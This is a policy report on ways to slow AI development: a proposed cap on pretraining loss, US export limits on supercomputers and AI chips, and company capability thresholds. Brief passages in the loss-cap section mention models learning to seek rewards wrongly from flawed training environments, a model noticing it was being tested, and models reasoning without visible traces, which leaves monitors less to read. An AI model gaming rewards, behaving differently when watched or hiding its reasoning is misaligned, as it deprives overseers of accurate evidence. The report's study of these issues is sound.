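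Lower loss is better, so a cap on capability sets a minimum loss. Pachocki didn't say what the first minimum should be. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that he also didn't name anyone to check compliance.

### The claim that better prediction brings new abilities

The proposal's technical claim is that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression. A model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits, so compression and prediction are the same skill. To predict the next line of a proof or a working program, a model has to learn something about how proofs and programs work. On this view, reinforcement learning and other later methods mostly make use of intelligence that pretraining has already produced.

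OpenAI tests its models on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

Models may soon reach that range. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted a trend to the published figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. At the faster rate, its successors would reach 0.70 in about eleven weeks and 0.68 in four months. At the older rate, they would reach those levels in about a year and a half and nearly two and a half years, respectively.

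Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the sudden bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz notes OpenAI's admission that its set of test code is small, but doubts that this explains the bend. Another concern is that recent models simply train on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured a set of open models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text and found that the results were closely correlated, so the choice of code may not matter much.

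### Loss, perplexity and tokens

A model reads text as tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over n tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. That is the middle of Pachocki's range. GPT-3.5's perplexity on the same test was about 2.7.

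The average loss is per token, so two models that predict a text equally well can have different averages if their developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose one developer's tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, turns a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens, and the model has an average loss of 1.6 nats per token (nats are the unit that natural logarithms give). Another developer's tokenizer turns the same text into 400 tokens, and the model has an average loss of 1.0 nats. The second model looks much better, with a perplexity of 2.7 against 5.0, but both have a total loss of 400 nats. One bit is 0.693 nats, so both totals equal 577 bits, or 0.577 bits per byte.

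Davidmanheim pointed out on the day of the proposal that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so it would look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy, which is true if developers report bits per byte, but developers would also need to measure loss on the same text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company now measures loss on its own code. An outside body could assemble a common test and keep it secret, since a model that had trained on the test text would have a misleadingly low loss.

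### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his own company's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months before February 2025 and by 0.054 in the 21 months after it, if an unreleased model is included in the second figure.

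| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

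*Each company measured loss on its own code. The scores are Anthropic's. Source: Kaplan's figures, in 机器之心.*

Kaplan's first objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 15.5 points apart. A floor between 0.876 and 0.902 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's three Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern.

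Anthropic calculated these scores with an internal version of a public scale that, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks. Anthropic has a stake in the argument, but the public scores support it too. In the data accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, o1 scores 142.3, o3 146.8 and GPT-4.5 137.2, and the margins of error for o3 and GPT-4.5 don't overlap. GPT-5.2 scores 26 points higher than the original GPT-4, although Mowshowitz finds little difference in their pretraining. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining.

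Pachocki had listed this limitation himself, and others had seen the general problem much earlier. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were writing laws around larger pretraining runs just as companies turned to other methods. Caputo also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits, but a year later OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall several times faster than before. A regulator who had stopped watching pretraining because of that evidence would have missed the change.

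Ivanov used 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much a cap would slow progress if reinforcement learning continued. He fitted a line that predicts a model's capability score from its release date and the loss of its pretrained base, after adjusting for tokenizers. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year at the open frontier. On those figures, a cap could at most halve the rate of progress. The margin of error on the 52 per cent runs from 35 to 75 per cent, and Ivanov doubts whether the result carries over to closed models, especially once companies have no other way to improve. Distillation may also inflate the estimate, because some open models probably learned from the answers of stronger models with lower loss, and a cap on everyone would make those stronger models scarcer.

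### Making the number worse

The second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways, such as changing how training winds down, adding a second training objective, or letting the test text drift away from the format the model was trained on. The model could be just as capable after reinforcement learning. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so a company loses nothing by making it worse, whereas lowering a capability score would require it to release a worse product or lie.

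The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has a blunter example. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one Z in the test text makes its loss infinite. An auditor would spot that trick, but a much milder one would be enough. If a model gave the right token a probability half a billion times too low once in every thousand tokens, its average loss would rise by 0.02, about as much as OpenAI's loss used to fall in a year.

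Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that a company had hidden. They admit that honest cases could be hard to judge. For example, a company might have good reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, even though this would raise their loss on the ordinary test. Davidmanheim still thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most of the alternatives.

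### Where the work would go

If a company can't improve its pretrained models, it can put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan's third objection, as quoted in The Rupture Brief, is that this "may be a more dangerous path". A company could take a small, cheap pretrained model and train it very heavily with rewards. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model earns these rewards. A mistake in one of them can teach a model to seek rewards in the wrong way. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

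Kaplan supports the argument with misbehaviour scores from automated tests of four Claude models that went through later training in the same batch. Lower scores are better. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 with 3.10, Opus 5.5 with 2.79 and Fable 5.2 with 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. The comparison also doesn't quite test the claim, because it covers strong and weak pretrained models without varying the amount of reinforcement learning, which is what a cap would change.

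OpenAI worries more about the opposite danger, that stronger pretrained models can do more without writing down their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts the evidence for this but expects monitors to improve along with pretraining. The two companies therefore disagree about which kind of training makes a model harder to control, and a cap on loss reflects OpenAI's view.

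### Unused progress

Developers can keep learning how to train better models while a cap limits what they train. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of algorithmic improvements that companies have found but not yet used. Someone could steal these improvements, or a company could break the agreement and catch up quickly. If efficiency continues to triple every year and the cap lasts 18 months, a developer could get about five times (3^1.5) as much out of the same compute on the day the cap ends.

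Larsen and colleagues support the cap despite the risk of an overhang. Delay gives people more time to work on safety, and an overhang cancels that benefit only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the delay did good. The burst may never come if the limits last or if governments and companies lift them gradually. Larsen and colleagues would favour the cap much more if it also limited progress in pretraining algorithms. That would shrink the overhang, but someone would have to supervise research as well as training runs. They also find it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, so they think a lasting slowdown would need more than a cap on loss.

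### Other ways to slow down

Larsen also co-wrote the main rival scheme, compute reallocation, in which companies log their chip-hours and shift them away from making models more capable. In Dean and Larsen's plan, the log would include the code and data for research jobs. The company would use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects classed as other work, so outsiders could judge the sorting.

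This covers reinforcement learning, because a chip-hour counts whichever stage of training uses it. However, capability research is hard to separate from other work. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety, but admit that they can't define the category precisely. A company could misclassify projects or do the work on somebody else's chips. Reallocation also creates its own overhang, since a company can move its chips back to capability research in a day.

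Kaplan prefers to keep loss as an early warning and add other measures: capability scores once all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. 机器之心 adds that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that companies wait some days before using a new model for capability research. Amodei has also said that Anthropic will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, a step that requires no common measure.

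### If loss stopped tracking capability

Whether loss tracks capability is still disputed. Over the long run the two have moved together, but from 2023 to 2025 OpenAI's models improved a great deal while their loss barely changed. In 2026 loss may instead have improved more than capability. 机器之心 cites METR's finding that gains in capability scores did not speed up nearly as much as the fall in loss did.

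If the link broke completely, there would be no reason for the limit itself, and the harm would depend on how the link broke. If new abilities came from something other than lower loss, the limit would let dangerous models through while their developers truthfully reported compliance. If loss fell without bringing new abilities, the limit would hold back harmless models, which is wasteful but much less serious.

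The rest of the agreement would keep some value. Better monitoring, common tests and properly challenged safety cases are worth having whatever makes the models capable. But the limit also gives companies their reason to reach the milestone, so if it never stopped anybody, the milestone would be little more than a good intention. Publishing the loss figures would still be useful. Kaplan needed OpenAI's published losses to show that GPT-4.5 and o3 were in the wrong order.

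Much depends on the "other measurements", which Pachocki left open. If they included a limit on capability scores, the agreement would have a backstop, a cruder rule that still applies when the main measure is wrong. If developers had agreed to stop at a loss below 0.88 or a score above 140, whichever came first, GPT-4o would have been within both limits, GPT-4.5 would have broken the loss limit, and o1 and o3 would have broken the score limit. But nobody can score a model until it has been through reinforcement learning, so the score limit could stop a company from using o3 only after the company had made it.

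## Export limits set by computer performance

Limits on training compute and pretraining loss are too new for anyone to know how well they will work over time. The United States has much longer experience with export limits based on computer speed, under which whether a company needs a licence to sell a machine abroad depends partly on how fast the machine is. It applied such limits to supercomputers in the 1990s and has applied others to AI chips since October 2022. Both times, engineers found ways around the measure within a few years, and officials eventually changed the measure as well as the threshold.

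### Supercomputers and MTOPS

In the 1990s the Commerce Department rated computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated the rating with a formula that depended mostly on the processors' clock rate, and never timed a real program. MTOPS measures speed, whereas training compute measures the total number of operations.

The export limits were meant to keep rival armed forces from designing better nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. They assumed that the calculations for this work needed a single machine above a certain speed, and that hostile countries could neither build such a machine nor buy one elsewhere. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), checked the second assumption in 1998. GAO's *Export Controls* concluded that countries such as China and Russia could not freely buy machines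 above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) from non-US suppliers.

From January 1996, US export rules sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while Iran, Iraq and Libya could get almost nothing. Tier 3 covered about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. A civilian buyer there could buy a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) without a licence, but a military buyer needed a licence for anything above 2,000.

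In a defence act for 1998, Congress also required exporters to tell the Commerce Department before they shipped a fast computer to a country of concern. The sale needed a licence if the Defense, State or Energy Department objected within ten days. The President had to justify every increase in the limit with a report on which foreign firms sold similar machines, what military uses the machines freed from the limit could have, and how those uses would affect national security.

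### How the limit rose

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Multiple of the 1996 limit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 1 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 2.9 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 12 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 27 |

*From August 2000 the same limit applied to military buyers.*

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold, doubling it about every ten months. Processors improved much more slowly, but officials were also raising the limit to accommodate ordinary business servers, which by then contained several processors each.

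Officials forecast which computers dealers would soon be selling by the thousand and set the limit slightly above their performance, as the increase of August 2000 shows. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the industry expected a new processor rated at 6,100 MTOPS that autumn, and a server with four of them would reach about 24,000. An eight-processor server rated at 26,000 was expected to be widely available early in 2001. The President set the limit at 28,000.

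There is a case for letting the limit follow the market, because a licence requirement for a machine that anyone can buy from a dealer in a third country costs American firms sales and protects nobody. But a limit set that way can no longer mark the speed at which machines become dangerous. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce Departments listed 172 military applications that people ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on machines between 20,000 and 28,000. The President's report to Congress discussed 22 of the 172. The study also cautioned that MTOPS was only a rough guide, since the same calculation might be possible on a slower machine. The first part of the technical claim was therefore doubtful even before the market overtook it.

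A limit based on the market also depends on an accurate forecast. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS rested on a prediction that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. Industry representatives had told Defense officials that such machines would flood the market, and the Commerce Department did no formal study of its own. When GAO contacted the ten manufacturers named in the President's report, only Unisys was making one. Some of the others had no plans to make one because they saw no software or customers for it.

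### Linking ordinary computers

By then clusters, which join many ordinary computers to work on one problem, had also undermined the limit. Clusters built from readily available parts that needed no licence had reached about 70,000 MTOPS by 1999, two and a half times the limit of August 2000. GAO printed photographs of two clusters, one at Clemson University in South Carolina and the other at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. GAO called the control of individual machines "ineffective". A Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysis had warned ten months earlier that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

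It was less clear how far a cluster could replace a supercomputer. The State Department said in 2002 that clusters had made fast computing impossible to control, but a Defense Department analysis had concluded in October 2001 that a cluster did not match a single machine. Experts at Los Alamos told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build.

How well a cluster can replace a supercomputer depends on the calculation. An engineer testing a thousand slightly different designs can divide them among computers that hardly need to communicate. A simulation of air flowing over a wing is harder to divide. Each computer handles a block of air, and neighbouring blocks have to exchange results at every step, so on a slow network the processors spend much of their time waiting. MTOPS did not measure network speed or how fast a processor gets data from memory, so a cluster and a supercomputer could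 have the same rating and very different uses. This also explains why GAO could call the limit ineffective in 2000 and still complain in 2002 that raising it would let countries buy machines they had struggled to build.

Officials eventually replaced the measure. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a new formula in December 2005, and the United States adopted it the following April, as BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.) The new measure, adjusted peak performance, is in weighted teraFLOPS:

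APP = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

R is each processor's peak speed in trillions of 64-bit calculations a second. The weight w is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and was typical of purpose-built supercomputers. The new limit for tier 3 was 0.75, so a machine with ordinary processors crossed it at 2.5 trillion calculations a second and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion. The weights were still based on the old assumption that special machines were more dangerous. They did little about clusters, and GAO had reported in 2000 that none of three replacements then under study would solve that problem.

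### What the AI chip rules measured

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted the sale of AI chips to China. It scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 312 × 16, or 4,992. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length keeps a chip's score about the same whichever length it uses.

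A chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training, just met both conditions. The second condition was based on a theory about AI training. Developers spread a large model over thousands of chips that must constantly share results, so fast chips with slow links should make a poor training cluster. The Defense Department had made much the same argument about clusters in 2001.

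| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 |

*Scores are 16-bit speed multiplied by 16, from the manufacturer's specifications.*

The limits applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid them by slowing the links and leaving the processor unchanged. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it made the same change to the newer H100 and called it the H800.

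DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and worked around the slow links in software. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips and limited how many machines the data for any one token could visit. The theory that slow links hamper training was correct, but it underestimated how much of the loss good engineers could recover.

A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link-speed test with simpler limits based on the processing score, now called total processing performance (TPP). Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, regardless of its link speed. The new limits were based on the theory that the total computing power a buyer can assemble is what matters.

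Sellers could avoid a limit on TPP alone by selling more, smaller chips. If an H100 were divided into four, each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the limit, but a buyer could join the quarters to get the whole chip again. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of 19.4, and each quarter would have the same density. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more, and a lighter procedure covered some chips that fell short of this threshold.

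Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 on the same large piece of silicon, giving it a density of 2.9. The lighter band began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2, so the H20 was just outside it on both counts. Because BIS no longer limited links, Nvidia restored them to full speed.

### Why memory bandwidth came to matter

The H20 can do about 15 per cent as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so it is a poor chip for pretraining. But it reads its memory faster than an H100 does, and neither the 2022 nor the 2023 limits covered memory speed.

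A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters in use from memory. If a model has 40 billion one-byte parameters, an H20 reads them in 10 milliseconds and can generate at most 100 tokens a second for one user. An H100 takes 12 milliseconds, which limits it to 84 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token, about 80 billion operations, takes the H20 less than a third of a millisecond, so its weak processor hardly slows generation.

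The H20 was competitive with the H100 for this work but not equal to it, because the H100 regains its advantage when many people use the model at once. A chip can then read the parameters once and do the arithmetic for every user's next token. On these figures, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at nearly 300.

When BIS wrote the 2023 rule, developers used much less compute to generate answers than they do now. From late 2024, models such as OpenAI's o1 wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer. Reinforcement learning uses compute in the same way, because the model has to write out many attempts. The assumption that only arithmetic speed mattered had been reasonable for pretraining, but pretraining was a shrinking part of what developers did.

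The government later updated its controls in stages. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of the fast memory itself (*BIS's Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions (2024)*), which mainly affected Chinese companies that wanted to put it in their own chips. In April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link speed, but three months later they said they would grant the licences.

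### The rules in 2026

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then went much further. Since 15 January, BIS has considered case by case any application to sell China chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. It previously presumed that it would refuse them. The change covers the H200, which has almost seven times the TPP of the H20. The other chip the rule names, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of 20,800, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. As in August 2000, officials appear to have decided which products to allow and then set the limit slightly above them.

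In a BIS statement (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The second reason has little to do with chip speed. It comes from a rival theory of the policy, that America gains more by keeping Chinese developers dependent on its chips than by withholding them. This works only if Chinese buyers cooperate. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, then the administration's AI adviser, said before the rule came out that China was "rejecting" the H200.

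These limits covered only shipments of chips, so Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet from data centres outside China (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on, though American companies operating there are mostly exempt. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced.

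"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would take about four months to do the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek's V3, and more than ten years to do 10^26. BIS adds up the chips in data centres that work together as one system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings. The rules of the 1990s had no way to prevent this. But the law firm already suggests operators consider whether to separate the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

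### Whether the controls slow China down

DeepSeek's results are better evidence against the 2022 limits than against controls in general, though people usually cite them to show that the controls failed. V3 and R1 came close to the best American models of their time at a fraction of the expected cost. The H800 was as fast as an H100 except for its slower links to other chips, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until late 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips.

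Smuggling also weakens the case for the controls, because even a well-chosen performance limit can fail to stop it. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that smuggling happens on a large scale and undermines the controls. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that investigators also suspect some of the chips in $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, ended up in China.

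Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would make exporters verify where their chips are, through inspections, declarations or signals from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that a company could move incriminating items off site before auditors arrive, because the bill allows "periodic" inspections and doesn't require random ones.

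Chinese developers can also get some of the benefit of American chips without having any, by training their models on the answers of American ones. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this. Limits on hardware don't stop this practice, which is called distillation. Distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so it is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

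Those who think the controls work reply that a shortage of compute still limits what Chinese companies can do. Using the same methods, a company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many experiments and serve ten times as many users. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would need about two years of efficiency gains to match the rival's present model, and by then the rival would have a better one. The black market and the rented data centres are also signs of a shortage, because few companies would pay a premium for smuggled chips, or train in Malaysia, if they could buy enough at home.

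China's coolness towards the H200 doesn't show that its AI companies have enough chips, because a government that wants to build up its own chip industry could discourage imports even during a shortage. Over time, that industry is the larger risk to the controls. If Huawei could make enough chips as good as Nvidia's, withholding Nvidia's would achieve nothing. BIS has tried to delay that too. In May 2025 it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

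The size of the export controls' effect remains a guess, because nobody can observe how China would have done with free access to chips. The leading Chinese models trail the American ones by months, a smaller gap than a tenfold shortage of compute alone would predict. Either the shortage is less than tenfold, or efficient engineering and training on other models' answers have made up for much of it. On this evidence, the controls have probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat but have clearly not kept them from building strong models.

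### What outlasted the numbers

No limit set in MTOPS remains in force, and the link-speed test in the AI chip limits lasted one year. The licensing system around these limits changed much less. When the formula changed in 2006, BIS rewrote the figures but kept the procedure for exporting computers below the limit and renamed it. Ten years later the President was still sending Congress the report that the 1998 act required, this time about a higher limit in weighted teraFLOPS (BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016)).

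Although the duty survived, GAO found that the President's reports fell short of the act's requirements in 2000 and 2002. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found the same after the formula changed. GAO had also recommended in 2000 that a panel of experts rethink the controls. The Commerce and Defense Departments replied that they were already studying the matter, but they produced no documents when GAO asked for them.

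Checks on the buyer depend least on the technical claims. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers too likely to help build weapons of mass destruction or missiles. In 2000, a computer centre in India that was on the list was advertising its own cluster design. An exporter needed a licence to sell that centre even the ordinary workstations that go into a cluster, so buying workstations and linking them together did not get around the rule. Since 2023, BIS has also required a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with its headquarters in China, wherever the company puts them, and BIS (2026) confirmed in May that this still applied. For these checks to work, somebody has to find out who the buyer is and what happens after delivery. In 2002 GAO reported that the United States had been unable to monitor how buyers used many of the computers it had sold to China.

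The January 2026 rule requires exporters to report how many of the chips they have sold in the United States, limit sales to China to half that number, have an American laboratory test samples, and list any remote users from China and seven other places. Customers must screen their own users. A regulator would want the names and test results whether arithmetic, memory or link speed turned out to matter most. The requirements would lose their purpose only if Chinese developers could train and run dangerous models on hardware that no government restricts.

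However, when anyone has to make these records still depends on the performance threshold. The Commerce Department had no file on a cluster of unlicensed computers in 1999 or, until November 2026, on most of the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

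## Company commitments triggered by dangerous capabilities

Training compute, pretraining loss and chip speed are all proxies for what an AI model can do. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have also made promises based on the abilities themselves. They describe levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. If a model reaches a threshold, its developer must have specified safeguards in place, usually stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

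In principle, a capability trigger fixes the main fault of a compute threshold, because it covers small models with dangerous abilities and exempts large harmless ones. But someone has to determine whether a model has those abilities, and so far the companies have mostly decided that themselves.

### The three main frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, grouping safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to more capable ones, while ASL-4 and above were left largely undefined. Under a since-replaced version of the policy that was in force in 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed one and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes a stronger commitment to pause development and deployment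 if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. All three now have thresholds that go well beyond weapons:

- In Anthropic's policy of July 2026, AI crosses one threshold when it speeds up research so much that a year brings as much progress "as one would see in two years at baseline", in the wording that Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes.
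- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention".
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, has a threshold for models whose use has left AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

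The companies test for such abilities in broadly similar ways, which the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, describes in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The least demanding test compares a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe. If the new model does worse on biology questions, the developer can usually stop there. Otherwise, testers look for a bottleneck, a skill whose absence experts think keeps most people from causing the harm, and check whether the model supplies it. The most demanding test simulates much of an attack. Novices attempt a harmless version of the steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds.

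These promises rest on five technical claims:

1. Developers can describe dangerous abilities before any model has them.
2. The abilities arrive gradually enough for periodic tests to catch them.
3. Tests can show that a model lacks an ability.
4. The safeguards will be ready when a model first needs them.
5. One developer's restraint lowers the total risk, even if its rivals carry on.

### Describing a danger in advance

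Developers foresaw the main dangers fairly well, listing biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research years before models were much good at any of them. They have had more trouble wording the thresholds exactly, which matters most when a model is close to one.

In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for fully automating the work of a junior researcher and one for dramatically speeding up progress. The February 2026 version of the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the growth of AI capabilities or merely doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic settled on the first meaning in an update of 2 April, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

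The two meanings gave different answers at the time. In March, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, its newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that figure is somewhat too high, but even half of it would have met a threshold based on productivity. Anthropic estimated that the speed of overall progress had less than doubled, which did not meet the threshold under the other meaning. It considers the April wording a clarification that did not change the substance of the rule. That is plausible, since more productive researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments, but Anthropic already had figures relevant to both readings when it chose between them.

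In May 2026 Anthropic also revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely. Such revisions can improve a rule, but they also mean that a capability threshold protects less than it seems to, because the developer can redefine the threshold while a model is approaching it.

### Whether abilities arrive suddenly

If a dangerous ability can appear suddenly, a safe result for one model is weak evidence that the next is safe. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected apparent cases of this. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 almost always failed at multi-digit arithmetic, but versions above about 13 billion parameters began to succeed.

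Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If only a fully correct answer counts, the model's success rate is p⁵. As p rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, the success rate goes from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent, which looks like a sudden leap. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave credit for each correct digit, the curves became smooth.

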